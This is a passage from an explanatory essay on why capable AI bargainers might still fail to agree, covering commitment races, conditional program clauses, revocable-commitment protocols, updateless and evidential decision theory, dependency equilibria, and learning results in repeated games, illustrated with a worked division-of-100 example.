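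If Bob is willing to look at certified programs and accept what he finds, he is already prepared to give way. If Alice knows this, she can demand 70 from everyone, obtain the certificate honestly, and wait for Bob to look. The clause lets her demand 70 from Bobs who look while still splitting evenly with Bobs who don't. Without it, she has to make the same demand of both, and she will choose 70 if she expects enough Bobs to look. Banning the clause would therefore help only if many Alices also expected to meet Bobs who don't look.

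### Clauses about clauses

Bob might respond with a penalty of his own. He could announce that he will look at Alice's program, accept 30 if she demands 70 from everyone, and refuse any deal if she demands more from him because he looked. If Alice learns of this before she commits, she has a reason to drop the clause that penalizes looking.

If she doesn't drop the clause, Bob does worse, because he now gets nothing from those who carry it, where before he would have got 30. At *p* = 0.8, he averages 40(1 − *r*) + 6, where *r* is the share of 50-demanders who carry the clause. This is more than the 40 he gets by staying blind only if the announcement reduces *r* to less than 0.15. Those who carry the clause could also respond to the announcement by demanding 70 from everyone. Bob would accept this, so he may end up encouraging the demands he most wanted to avoid.

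Alice could add a further clause, such as one that demands 70 from any Bob who has made such an announcement, on the theory that he won't want to fight. Or she could close her channel so that she never hears it. Bob could prepare for either of these, and so on. DiGiovanni's account doesn't show where this ends, though in practice it has to, because each agent eventually commits to a single finite program. But an agent isn't guaranteed to gain from a last clause that the other side failed to anticipate. If each has written its final clause without knowing the other's, both may refuse.

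The same incentive seems to reappear at every level. Whatever rule Bob adopts for responding to Alice's program, she would like to know it and write her program accordingly, and he would like her to believe that she has nothing to gain by doing so. This doesn't show that they will fail, but it does mean that they can't settle the matter just by allowing more elaborate conditions, as the optimistic view would need.

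### The missing model

DiGiovanni presents this argument in words, without numbers. He says he knows of no public writing that spells it out precisely. The existing mathematics of program games doesn't do so either. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) observes that this literature covers the Nash equilibria of such games, but not how players might fail to coordinate on one.

The sums above hold *p* and *r* fixed, but in a full model they would depend on each other and on what Bob does. Suppose all Bobs stay blind and demand 50, and all Alices know it. An Alice who demands 70 then gets nothing, so she should switch to 50. If all such Alices switch, *p* rises to 1 and the conflicts disappear, although nobody ever looks. If the Alices instead know that all Bobs look and give way, they should all demand 70, and there is again no conflict. Blindness leads to conflict only when some agents are wrong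 about what others will do. DiGiovanni accepts this, but argues that an agent may have good reason not to find out.

No one has measured how often either clause would appear in the programs of real AIs. The only frequencies we have come from a laboratory game in which people were told in advance that the other player would know whether they had looked. They are evidence that not looking can be a sensible response to a known penalty. We can still only guess whether Alice would write the penalty into her program unprompted, before meeting Bob. DiGiovanni has given a plausible reason why she might, which is enough to show that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that conflict is likely.

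### "Moving first" and "being exploited"

DiGiovanni thinks that an explanation should set out the actions open to Bob, what Bob believes Alice's program would do in response to each, why he believes it, and which action he therefore expects to turn out best. For this reason, DiGiovanni objects to summing up the argument by saying that Bob wants to move first, just as he objects to talk of not wanting to be exploited. Bob needn't literally maximise expected utility, since any sensible way of weighing consequences by their value and likelihood will do.

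The table shows why the phrases are a poor guide: knowing that Bob moves second isn't enough to tell whether he does better by looking. At *p* = 0.8, a Bob who looks moves second in every row, but he averages 42.8 when *r* is 0.2, which is better than staying blind, and 36.4 when *r* is 0.6, which is worse.

Whether Bob gets exploited is also a poor guide to whether he should look. When *r* is 0.2, a Bob who looks has to settle for 30 in 36% of encounters, and in almost half of these Alice would have given him 50 if he had stayed blind. He could fairly call that exploitation. A blind Bob avoids it, but he gets nothing in 20% of encounters and earns less overall.

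In DiGiovanni's own example, Alice has committed to take part in an arrangement that would leave both her and Bob better off, provided that Bob's program meets certain conditions. Bob doesn't yet know about this offer because he has avoided learning anything about her commitments. If he thinks of himself as moving first, he may decide to ignore all such offers, since responding to one would mean moving second. DiGiovanni doesn't find this convincing. It's possible that Bob would do worse by responding to any information about Alice's program, but somebody would have to explain why. Alice gains from her clause because Bob is likely to concede if he responds to her *demands*, but he can respond to a mutually beneficial offer without conceding anything.

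He has similar doubts about the notion of "bargaining power". He uses it as shorthand, but thinks it can mislead people into assuming that any step to reduce conflict must weaken the agent that takes it.

This matters for prediction because AIs might use crude heuristics anyway. DiGiovanni grants that if humans and current AIs find a heuristic intuitive, this is some evidence that future AI bargainers will too, although he finds it hard to say how strong the evidence is. An AI that refused to look at anything because "moving second is for losers" would be dangerous, but it would be acting from a bad habit that one could hope to train out. An AI that refused because it had correctly estimated *p* and *r* would be harder to dissuade.

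### Making commitments revocable

The online post *Boomerang* proposes a protocol for clashes that happen only because news of a commitment travels slowly, as with Schelling's letters. Its main idea is that commitments become binding only after a fixed delay.

The protocol needs a shared system for making commitments, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that can establish when each agent published its commitment. Commitments start out tentative, and before the delay runs out, each agent decides whether to keep or revoke its own. It submits this decision in scrambled form, which fixes the decision without revealing it. To stop agents from making their commitments credible early, anyone who learns an agent's decision ahead of time can cancel that agent's commitment. An agent can make its decision depend on another's only if its own commitment becomes binding after the other's.

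The post illustrates this with a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who dares while the other swerves gains 10, and a driver who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to dare. One second later, before the news reaches him, Bob does the same. In the ordinary game they would crash. Under the protocol, both learn that Alice was first, and Bob can submit a decision to revoke his commitment if she keeps hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves and they avoid the crash.

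A further rule makes better deals possible by letting an agent whose commitment is due to bind later allow the earlier commitment to depend on its own. Bob can then offer that, if Alice stops her car, he will stop his too, publicly declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 unit. If she accepts, she gets 11 instead of 10 and he loses 1 instead of 20.

This deals well with clashes that neither side intended. In the division of 100, if Alice and Bob both tentatively demand 70 within moments of each other, the later one can drop to 30. The delay also gives them time to discover conflicts between complicated commitments that may not be obvious at first. Because Alice can't make her decision depend on Bob's later one, she can't write a clause that penalises him for adapting.

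She hardly needs such a clause, though. The protocol works by making it clear which agent should give way, and that agent is still worse off for it. The post acknowledges this when it says that being unable to respond to others is "actually a privilege". Agents still race to publish first, though the protocol is meant to confine the race to the very beginning. Bob could also keep his commitment despite being second, hoping that Alice will back down. According to the post, this should be rare, because both would know who was first and revoking would be the safe and expected thing to do.

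A commenter objected that an agent able to commit first would make an irrevocable commitment outside the protocol. Someone replied that the first agent loses nothing under the protocol, because its commitment becomes binding before the second agent's and the second agent can see this. The option to revoke is for the agent that committed too late. The commenter answered that the standard problem doesn't include delayed news, and that a revocable commitment is only a statement of intent. Those replying conceded that outside commitments would have to be considerably more costly or less credible, and that arranging this "would require a crazy amount of cooperation".

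Whether Bob should join depends partly on how fast he is. If the first gets 70 and the second gets 30, and he and Alice are equally likely to be first, each averages 50 and they never fight. If Alice has a better connection and is first nine times out of ten, Bob averages only 34. The post suggests adopting the protocol early, before agents know which of them it will favour. Joining also shows others that Bob has agreed to keep his commitments revocable for a while, so an agent that hasn't joined can demand 70 by some other, irrevocable means and expect him to adjust.

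## Whether capable agents would reason alike

Bob can lose by looking at Alice's program or by submitting one that adapts to hers. He might avoid both risks if he and Alice think in the same way, because each would then have reason to expect a compatible demand from the other without looking at anything.

### Copies dividing 100

The clearest case of agents reasoning alike is when Alice and Bob are exact copies of one AI, with the same information and stakes. Whatever reasoning leads Alice to a demand leads Bob to the same demand, so only three outcomes are possible: both get 30, both get 50, or both demand 70 and get nothing. Each copy can work this out, so each demands 50.

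An agent that considers only what its choice causes can't use this argument. Alice's demand doesn't cause Bob's, so such an agent in her place treats his demand as already fixed, and if it thinks he will probably settle for 30, it demands 70. Evidential and functional decision theory both take the link between the demands into account. Under evidential decision theory, Alice treats her demand as evidence about Bob's, so demanding 70 gives her strong evidence that he is demanding 70 too. Under functional decision theory, she regards her decision as the output of a procedure that Bob is also running, so it determines both demands. For exact copies, both theories lead to the same demand.

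Copies can choose matching programs in the same way, though copies that think alike don't always choose the same text. If each submitted the contract that gives it 70, Alice would submit 70/30, Bob would submit 30/70, and they would fight. Each can foresee this, so each submits the 50/50 contract instead.

Alice can prefer an even split without thinking that Bob is an exact copy of her. Suppose she believes that his demand will match hers with probability *s*, whatever she demands. Otherwise, she expects him to demand 30, 50 or 70 with the earlier probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%. Demanding 70 then gets her 52.5(1 − *s*) on average, and demanding 50 gets her 50*s* + 45(1 − *s*), so demanding 50 is better once *s* is above about 13%. If she is certain that Bob will demand 30 whenever he doesn't match her, *s* has to be above 2/7, or about 29%. That is the highest threshold under any beliefs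 about what Bob does when he doesn't match her, as long as conflict is worth nothing to her. If she would get 30 from fighting, the highest threshold rises to 50%.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet, so the argument is stronger than it might first appear. It also works if the belief is false. If Alice and Bob each wrongly think the other's demand probably matches their own, both still demand 50 and they agree.

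### Dependency equilibria

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) models choices linked in this way mathematically. Treutlein examines whether agents in parts of a very large universe that can't affect each other could still benefit each other because they reason alike. The paper's main tool is the dependency equilibrium, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

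In a dependency equilibrium, a player's expectations about the others can vary with its own action, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it treats their strategies as fixed. The players all share one belief about how likely each combination of actions is. Each player uses this belief to work out how the others would probably act given that it takes a particular action, and how well it would then do. The belief is an equilibrium if every action it gives a player some chance of taking does at least as well, by this calculation, as any other action open to that player.

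Nobody can calculate what follows from an action that has no chance of happening. The definition therefore uses a series of beliefs that give every action at least a small probability, and is based on what happens as the unexpected actions become less and less likely.

Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Any outcome that leaves every player at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome. If the players' choices are independent, only Nash equilibria remain, so any improvement over those equilibria requires the choices to be correlated.

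For bargaining, the theorem allows too many outcomes. In the division of 100, the wasteful Nash equilibrium in which each agent demands 70 with probability 4/7 and 30 otherwise is worth 30 to each. All six combinations of demands that avoid conflict give both agents at least 30, so all six are dependency equilibria, including 30 each, which leaves 40 units unclaimed. That outcome only requires Alice and Bob to believe that if either asked for more, the other would turn out to be choosing at random between 70 and 30, and so asking for more would gain nothing. The wasteful mixture is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is.

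A link between two agents' choices can support a 70/30 split just as well as a 50/50 one. Treutlein recognises that agents who cooperate this way still have a bargaining problem, and suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural focal point. To reach an efficient outcome, the agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's interests, so they need to agree on the weights.

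They also need to agree on what would happen without a deal, which is hard to define when nobody negotiates. If Alice and Bob both use the Nash solution and assume that each would get nothing without a deal, each demands 50. But if Alice instead assumes that they would fight, and that the fight would be worth 30 to her and 10 to Bob, the Nash solution gives her 60. Her demand would then be incompatible with Bob's demand of 50, even though both use the same solution.

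Treutlein calls the assumption of a shared belief too restrictive unless something forces the players to hold it, such as repeated interaction or simulating each other. The paper also considers players who might have different decision procedures. It assumes that the dissimilar ones act independently, and finds that their presence only reduces the weight a player gives to cooperating with them. In a universe with enough players, even a small proportion of similar ones can make cooperation worthwhile. Alice is dealing only with Bob, so if he is dissimilar, there are no other players to make up for it. Alice and Bob would need a version in which different kinds of player favour different bargaining solutions, which Treutlein leaves to future work.

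### Sharing a theory without sharing a procedure

DiGiovanni accepts that sufficiently similar agents might coordinate like this, but doubts that capable agents will be similar enough. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he distinguishes an agent's decision theory, the ideal it consults (such as evidential decision theory), from its decision procedure, the whole process that takes it from its evidence to a choice. Two agents with the same theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. He later added that they might also start with different evidence.

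Two agents can end up fighting even if they differ over only one of these things, such as how similar they are. Suppose Alice and Bob are both evidential reasoners who think that a counterpart unlike themselves would demand 30, 50 or 70 with the probabilities above. Alice notices that their designs are similar and puts *s* at 40%. Bob pays more attention to how differently they were trained and puts it at 5%. Demanding 50 is worth 47 to Alice and demanding 70 only 31.5, so she demands 50. Demanding 50 is worth about 45 to Bob and demanding 70 about 50, so he demands 70. These demands are incompatible, so they fight.

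DiGiovanni argues that no bargaining procedure is best in itself, because a procedure's success depends on whom the agent meets. Very capable agents therefore might not converge on one procedure, as they presumably would in arithmetic. An AI whose early counterparts usually gave way would learn different habits from one whose counterparts usually refused. Two AIs with different prior beliefs about their counterparts could also develop different procedures, however capable they became. And AIs may face high-stakes bargaining before they are capable enough to have converged.

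DiGiovanni also doubts that competition will favour agents that take non-causal links into account. If an agent benefits from being seen to cooperate, it can commit to cooperating beforehand even if it considers only the causal effects of its actions. If the other side can't see the commitment before making its own, he sees little reason for selection to favour a fair demand over a hawkish one that looks better given the agent's beliefs.

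Some kinds of learning may even discourage the reasoning that the copies rely on. DiGiovanni quotes an argument by Scott Garrabrant about an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The agent sometimes defects at random in order to learn. The opponent can't predict these defections, so it cooperates and the agent does well. The agent learns that defecting gets a better result, and the opponent then learns to expect defection. The agent never learns that the link between their choices made cooperation worthwhile, because its random defections break that link.

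An agent might also want to break the link deliberately. In the discussion under his post, DiGiovanni notes that if Bob can make his decision independent of Alice's, and is confident enough that she will concede, he has an incentive to do so and demand more. Exact copies couldn't exploit this, because if one decided to break the link, the other would too, and both would demand 70. But Bob may be similar to Alice in most respects and still think of this trick when she doesn't.

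### Near-copies with different interests

Two agents that reason identically may still have different interests, and then it isn't obvious what counts as making the same choice. In the earlier example, the Nash solution gives each agent 50, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice about 67 and Bob 33. If Alice and Bob are copies of one AI working for different owners, and both follow the rule "use whichever reputable standard favours my owner", she demands 67 and he demands 50.

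Each can see that this would fail, so each considers giving way. If Alice moves from her favoured standard to the Nash solution, Bob could respond in two ways, both consistent with the two agents reasoning in exactly the same way. He might also use the Nash solution, and they would divide everything evenly. Or he might adopt the standard that favours Alice. He would then demand 33 while Alice demands 50, and 17 units would go to waste.

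So Alice and Bob must choose a standard in similar ways, not just share general methods. Their different interests must also either not affect that choice or affect it in ways that happen to be compatible. Agents that meet these conditions have already nearly solved their bargaining problem. An argument from similarity is therefore most convincing for copies in symmetrical situations, and it weakens quickly once the agents want different divisions and several standards look reasonable.

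### What updatelessness repairs

Some writers expect updateless agents, which stick to the policy that looked best beforehand, to escape these problems. The usual example of updateless reasoning is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a loss. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

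As DiGiovanni argued, this may prevent hasty commitments, but it leaves two updateless agents playing simultaneous Chicken. If each can demand only 70 or 30, demanding 70 is the better bet for an agent whose prior gives the other more than a 3/7 chance of demanding 30. Alice might put that chance at 60% and Bob at 50%. Their priors differ, but both are above the threshold, so each correctly follows the policy that looked best beforehand and demands 70.

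*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a general trade-off between using information and keeping bargaining power. Bob's choice about whether to look is one example. Even thinking can weaken an agent's bargaining position, because a rough guess about what a rational opponent would do is already information about the opponent. An agent worried about this may commit after very little thought.

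Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness has nothing to do with fearing information. An updateless agent can learn anything, because it then reacts as its past self would have wanted. Learning something could leave it worse off only if another agent punished it for learning, and the punisher should lose by doing so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, but replied that it is difficult to decide beforehand which information should affect one's actions, since no rule for this is right under every set of beliefs. Agents with different priors will choose different rules, and may end up with incompatible policies.

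Another commenter suggested a compromise in which agents respond to the results of their own calculations but not to observations, so they never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that some agents might still see an advantage in ignoring what they could calculate. He would expect to accept the compromise if everyone else did, but agents might make commitments before any such agreement. The commenter was willing to lose some value for the sake of a simpler rule.

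Another, more basic objection was that an updateless agent's decision is already implicit in its program, so it is unclear how two such agents could race to decide first. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result until it has done the reasoning. If each thought the other's action was completely independent of its own, there would be no race. The race starts when an agent thinks something like "the other will simulate me and respond as well as it can", which makes aggression attractive.

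So non-causal links between decisions don't always favour peace. If Alice thinks Bob reasons as she does, she expects him to demand 70 if she does. If she thinks he predicts her demand and adapts to it, she expects him to respond to 70 by demanding 30. If these are the only two possibilities, she should demand 70 when the second is more than 5/7 likely. The claim that advanced AIs will understand each other deeply leaves open which of these they will believe.

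### Whether more intelligence would help

Soto grants that for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, it is a good rule of thumb to assume that superintelligent agents would find a way, even if nobody can yet describe it. But he thinks bargaining is more like beating a copy of oneself at Go, which gets harder as the player improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves, and it takes a further argument to show that the first effect is stronger.

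A commenter asked about "logical handshakes", in which each agent models the others and carries out its part of a joint policy if it is confident enough that they will carry out theirs. Soto thought this was among the more promising possibilities. It works if the agents start out optimistic enough about each other, or if they think it safe enough to keep reasoning about each other until they are. A race to commit could cut that reasoning short. Overall, he put the chance that most superintelligences would easily coordinate on efficient outcomes below 50%.

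Soto did not conclude that conflict was likely. Another commenter said that game theory was the obstacle, and that problems with several players can't be reduced to problems with one. Soto agreed, but he thought that practical solutions fitted to the agents that exist might conceivably shrink the problem to almost nothing. The theory rules out only a solution that works for every possible set of priors.

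It's also unclear whether competition would make agents more or less updateless. Agents that act only on their priors may end up in disastrous conflicts, but others may exploit agents that always respond to them and take their resources.

### Commitments made before thinking of everything

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some possibility at all, which is worse than misjudging its probability. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of the missing possibility. One concern in the paper is that an AI could commit before it has imagined some of the attitudes to fairness that its counterparts might have.

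In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. Always daring works against a normal predictor, which foresees this and swerves, but some predictors may be "crazy" and dare regardless. If the probability of a crazy predictor is *p*, Alice's expected payoff is −10*p* if she always dares and −1 if she swerves when the predictor dares. She should therefore be ready to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

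Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors until she sees one dare. If she is a closed-minded updateless agent, she sticks to her original policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks which prior she should have had if she had known crazy predictors were possible, and follows the policy that would have been best given that prior. If she decides she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal probability, always daring was worth −5, so she swerves.

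A normal predictor can exploit this, even though it seems plainly better. The predictor foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors, and that she will then swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always have both the policy that is best by its improved prior and complete protection from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first, and in the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness* they defend judging a commitment by the prior the agent should have had rather than from its less aware perspective.

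Open-mindedness might prevent a war between the AIs that bound themselves to different bargaining solutions. An open-minded Alice who had never heard of the Nash solution could reconsider her commitment when she met a Bob who used it. But she might still conclude that she should have insisted on 67 if, under her revised prior, most Bobs were likely to concede. Bob would also have a reason to make her consider stubborn counterparts, whether or not he was stubborn himself. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for instance because a fixed policy could be easier for others to simulate and therefore more convincing.

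Soto thinks open-mindedness leaves the basic trade-off in place and helps mainly by identifying partial commitments that are likely to be safe. A commenter replied that an agent has good reason to stop being open-minded only if it knows specific reasons why staying open-minded would hurt it, and that in this case the approach itself can justify stopping. Demski (2024) supports the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory).

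### Choosing from behind a veil

If Alice and Bob disagree because they reason from different positions, they could try to reason from a shared one. In an online discussion of commitment races, one participant suggested that agents should keep the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing who they were or what they valued. No agent in that position would want a destructive race.

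This would solve the problem of near-copies working for different owners, at least if both used the same veil. It would also rule out conflict in the division of 100. But it doesn't by itself choose a division. An agent that is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, and cares only about its average share, expects 50 from an even split and 50 from a 70/30 split. If it dislikes risk, it prefers the even split. If it thinks Alice benefits twice as much as Bob from each unit, it gives her everything. The agents must therefore agree on how to treat risk, how to compare their interests, and how likely they are to be each kind of agent.

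A reply in the same discussion made a related objection. Many minds might find, say, five veils natural, each better for some agents than for others. Alice could commit early to the one that suits her and expect everyone else to accept it, and agents would again race to commit, this time to their preferred veil.

The critic also argued that aggressive commitments might look good even from behind a veil of ignorance. If a few powerful agents would gain enormously from aggression, an agent that might be one of them could judge the risk worth taking. The first participant asked why this would be a problem, since it would be the best outcome overall. The critic answered that it would be best only by a particular way of adding up interests. An agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips could then claim nearly everything, and someone who cares about happy people has no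 reason to agree to that rule. The critic still thought the proposal might mostly work among the agents that actually exist, and had intuitions both ways about whether it would get started.

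## Whether agents would predict each other well enough

Alice could predict what Bob will do without thinking like him, by studying his past bargains or working out what a sensible agent in his place would demand. If both agents predict each other correctly and choose the best reply to their predictions, they play a Nash equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which they name definite demands ends in conflict. But *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) describes game theory as resting on two "heroic assumptions", that agents are rational and that they have correct expectations about each other.

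The predictions don't have to be very accurate for the agents to avoid conflict. Suppose Bob is going to demand 50, while Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that he demands 30, a 30% chance that he demands 50 and a 10% chance that he demands 70. Her expected payoff is 45 if she demands 50 and 42 if she demands 70, so she demands 50 and they agree. With the earlier probabilities of 75%, 15% and 10%, she demands 70 and they fight. Since a shift of 15 percentage points in her beliefs can turn agreement into conflict, it matters what would keep capable agents' beliefs within the range that leads to agreement.

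### What rationality rules out

Suppose Alice and Bob are both rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. Bernheim and Pearce worked out what it implies, and they call the strategies that remain possible "rationalizable". *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability* (Hu and Kaneko, 2012) describes a procedure for finding them. It starts with every strategy and removes any that is not a best reply to something the other player might do. It then removes any that was a best reply only to strategies already removed, and repeats this step until no more can be removed.

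In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first step removes cooperation, but in the division of 100 no step removes any demand, because each is the best reply to some demand: 30 to 70, 50 to 50, and 70 to 30. The same is true if agents can demand any whole number up to 100.

Alice can demand 70 because she expects Bob to demand 30. She can explain his demand by supposing that he expects her to demand 70, and explain that expectation by supposing that he thinks she expects him to demand 30. She never has to assume that anyone is irrational. If Bob reasons the same way with the roles reversed, both demand 70.

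Ruling out some demands doesn't necessarily prevent incompatible ones. Suppose everyone knows that Bob's owners would fine him 25 units for demanding 70. He would then get at most 45 from that demand, and he could get 50 by demanding 50, so he won't demand 70. Alice's demand of 30 was a best reply only to his demand of 70, so she won't demand 30 either. She can still demand 50 or 70, and he can still demand 30 or 50, so they will fight if she demands 70 and he demands 50.

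In a 1984 passage that DiGiovanni quotes, Pearce criticizes the common argument that a player can deduce the other's strategy by imagining itself in the other's position. The argument works only if the other has just one rational choice. If there are several, a player may guess wrong and choose the best reply to the wrong strategy.

One could also assume that the players' beliefs about each other's strategies are common knowledge. Bicchieri, whom DiGiovanni also quotes, finds this implausible, and adds that common knowledge wouldn't guarantee correct expectations if the beliefs were inconsistent to begin with. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect the other to demand 30, and each then learns of the other's expectation. Alice realises that Bob was about to demand 70, so she switches to 30. Bob switches to 30 for the same reason, and they leave 40 units unclaimed. If both foresee this, each has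 a reason to go back to 70.

Hu and Kaneko defend the Nash theory. As they formulate it, a player must choose a strategy that is best against *every* choice it thinks the other might make, whereas rationalizability only requires the strategy to be best against *at least one* of them. They think the stricter requirement better fits the idea that the other player is free to choose.

But Hu and Kaneko accept that the theory gives no definite recommendation when the parts of different equilibria don't fit together. The division of 100 is such a game, since Alice's part of the 70/30 equilibrium and Bob's part of the 30/70 equilibrium add up to 140. They say these games need additional principles, such as symmetry or efficiency. Efficiency doesn't help Alice and Bob, because all three equilibria are efficient. Symmetry selects the even split, but each agent would need a reason to expect the other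 to apply it.

### Learning from repeated play

Experience could give them such a reason. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat the same game indefinitely. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, uses the rules of probability to update them as it sees what the others do, and maximises its own payoff. If the initial beliefs are compatible with the players' actual strategies, their predictions eventually become accurate and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

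A belief meets the condition if it gives the other player's actual strategy any positive probability. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth". Suppose Alice is sure that Bob makes the same demand in every round, and gives 30, 50 and 70 the same probabilities as before. In fact, he always demands 50. She demands 70 in the first round and gets nothing, but she learns that his demand is 50, so she demands 50 from then on.

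Suppose that Bob is also learning and starts with the same beliefs about Alice. Both demand 70 in the first round. Each concludes that the other always demands 70, so both demand 30 in the second round. Each had thought this impossible because neither had considered an opponent that adapts. Alice could add adaptive opponents to her beliefs, but then she might decide to keep demanding 70 until Bob gives in, and he may not have considered that possibility.

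Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that this difficulty is quite general. In his model, each player regards some strategies as conventional, such as all those that depend only on the last ten rounds, and chooses a conventional strategy whenever one is optimal. The set of conventional strategies must not be chosen to favour an equilibrium. Nachbar proves that if neither player has a strategy that is always at least as good as their others, and both care little enough about the future, then the players can't both be able to learn to predict any conventional opponent and also both have a conventional strategy that is a best reply to their beliefs. The division of 100 meets the first of these conditions. In some games, including Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, the result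 holds however patient the players are.

The reason is that for any definite strategy a player might adopt, the conventional set also contains an opposing strategy against which it does badly in every round. A player that could learn to predict this opponent would want to respond to it, which would require a more complicated strategy than any in the set. If both players choose such strategies, neither can count on having learned to predict the other. Nachbar's point is that caution and rationality don't guarantee success, though he adds that failure need not be likely.

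In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, not every conventional strategy. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Bargaining is partly a coordination game, so the result is encouraging for Alice and Bob.

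Another approach is to find a set of strategies large enough to contain the best replies to its own members. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) does this with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. In an infinitely repeated game, agents with access to such an oracle eventually choose nearly best replies to each other. That paper says each agent must know the game and that the others learn as it does, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) holds that the second requirement is unnecessary. Both results concern agents that share a very unusual resource, and it is unclear how much they tell us about real AIs.

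Agents without the right knowledge can also hold false beliefs that they never test. Suppose demands can go up to 100, and Alice is convinced that if she ever asks for more than 30, Bob will demand everything from then on. If she cares enough about the future, she asks for 30 every time and never finds out that Bob would have accepted an even split.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a stronger negative result for a narrower class of games. In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they don't. Foster and Young use prizes such as an ice cream or a milk shake instead of money, so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. If A is sure enough that B will play tails, A plays tails. But if B predicts this, B plays heads, and A's prediction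 is wrong. They can both predict well only if at least one of them randomises. A rational player randomises only when it values its two options exactly equally, which has zero probability when the values are drawn from a continuous range. So in almost every round, at least one player makes a bad prediction. The theorem holds whatever the players initially believe, whatever method they learn by and however far ahead they look.

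The theorem undermines the general claim that rational agents with enough experience always learn to predict each other. Alice and Bob are in a better position, since they know each other's payoffs and both want their demands to be compatible, so the theorem doesn't show that they would fail.

Bob may also prefer to shape what Alice learns. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) argues that in many games, a player whose opponents learn and respond one round at a time has no incentive to do the same. Suppose it takes four rounds of conflict to convince Alice that Bob will always demand 70, after which she settles for 30. Bob gives up 50 in each of those four rounds and then gains an extra 20 in every later round, so he breaks even after 14 rounds. If Alice is also trying to convince Bob that she will always demand 70, the conflict could last much longer.

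Mailath looks to evolutionary game theory for a better justification of Nash equilibrium because he finds the traditional ones "not compelling". In these models, agents eventually play an equilibrium in a range of settings, and the models also help identify which equilibria are more plausible. This is a good reason to expect settled conventions in a population that bargains often, but a weaker reason to expect two AIs to agree the first time they divide something very large.

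### Why past behaviour may not be enough

DiGiovanni makes a similar point about the learning theorems. Alice needs to predict which program Bob will choose in their current bargain. His earlier choices depended on what he then believed about other agents' reasoning, and he has presumably revised those beliefs since, partly by trying to make similar predictions himself. The earlier bargains may also have involved much lower stakes, or taken place where some authority could keep order. It's unclear how Alice should extrapolate from those bargains to this one.

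Suppose Bob has split evenly in a thousand small disputes. He may care about equal division, or he may have wanted a good reputation, which was worth more to him than the extra 20 units he might have won each time. Both explanations fit his record, but they imply different demands in a final bargain over something enormous. Observing a thousand more small disputes wouldn't help much to tell them apart, but inspecting Bob's reasoning might help, if he allowed it.

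But she may have a reason not to look, as Bob did in DiGiovanni's argument about the server. An agent that knew enough about its counterpart for equilibrium to be a sensible prediction could end up in a worse equilibrium than it might have otherwise. DiGiovanni says he knows of no standard justification for predicting Nash equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive. This seems to be his most distinctive objection, since the others would weaken as agents got better at gathering evidence.

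In game theory, a *Bayesian* Nash equilibrium allows players to be uncertain about each other's private information, but still requires each to correctly expect how the other would act given any particular private information. For example, Alice might not know whether fighting is worth 0 or 40 to Bob, but she would know that he would accept 30 if it is worth 0 and insist on 50 if it is worth 40.

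DiGiovanni regards this as an improvement on ordinary Nash equilibrium, but not a sufficient one. Alice doesn't know Bob's program, and unlike private information, the program is something he chooses strategically. Treating "Bob with a program that demands 70" and "Bob with a program that demands 50" as two types and giving each a probability wouldn't help answer what Alice should expect Bob to choose, because she would still need a basis for those probabilities.

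DiGiovanni prefers to model agents as individuals who make decisions under uncertainty, and to ask what they might plausibly believe about each other and why. He quotes the philosopher Stalnaker, who held that decisions involving other agents need no special concept of rationality. On this view, Alice should treat Bob's choice like the weather, as a fact she is uncertain about. His goals matter because they help her predict what he will do. This approach is less tidy than solving for an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni expects it to yield only fairly coarse predictions.

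### Focal points

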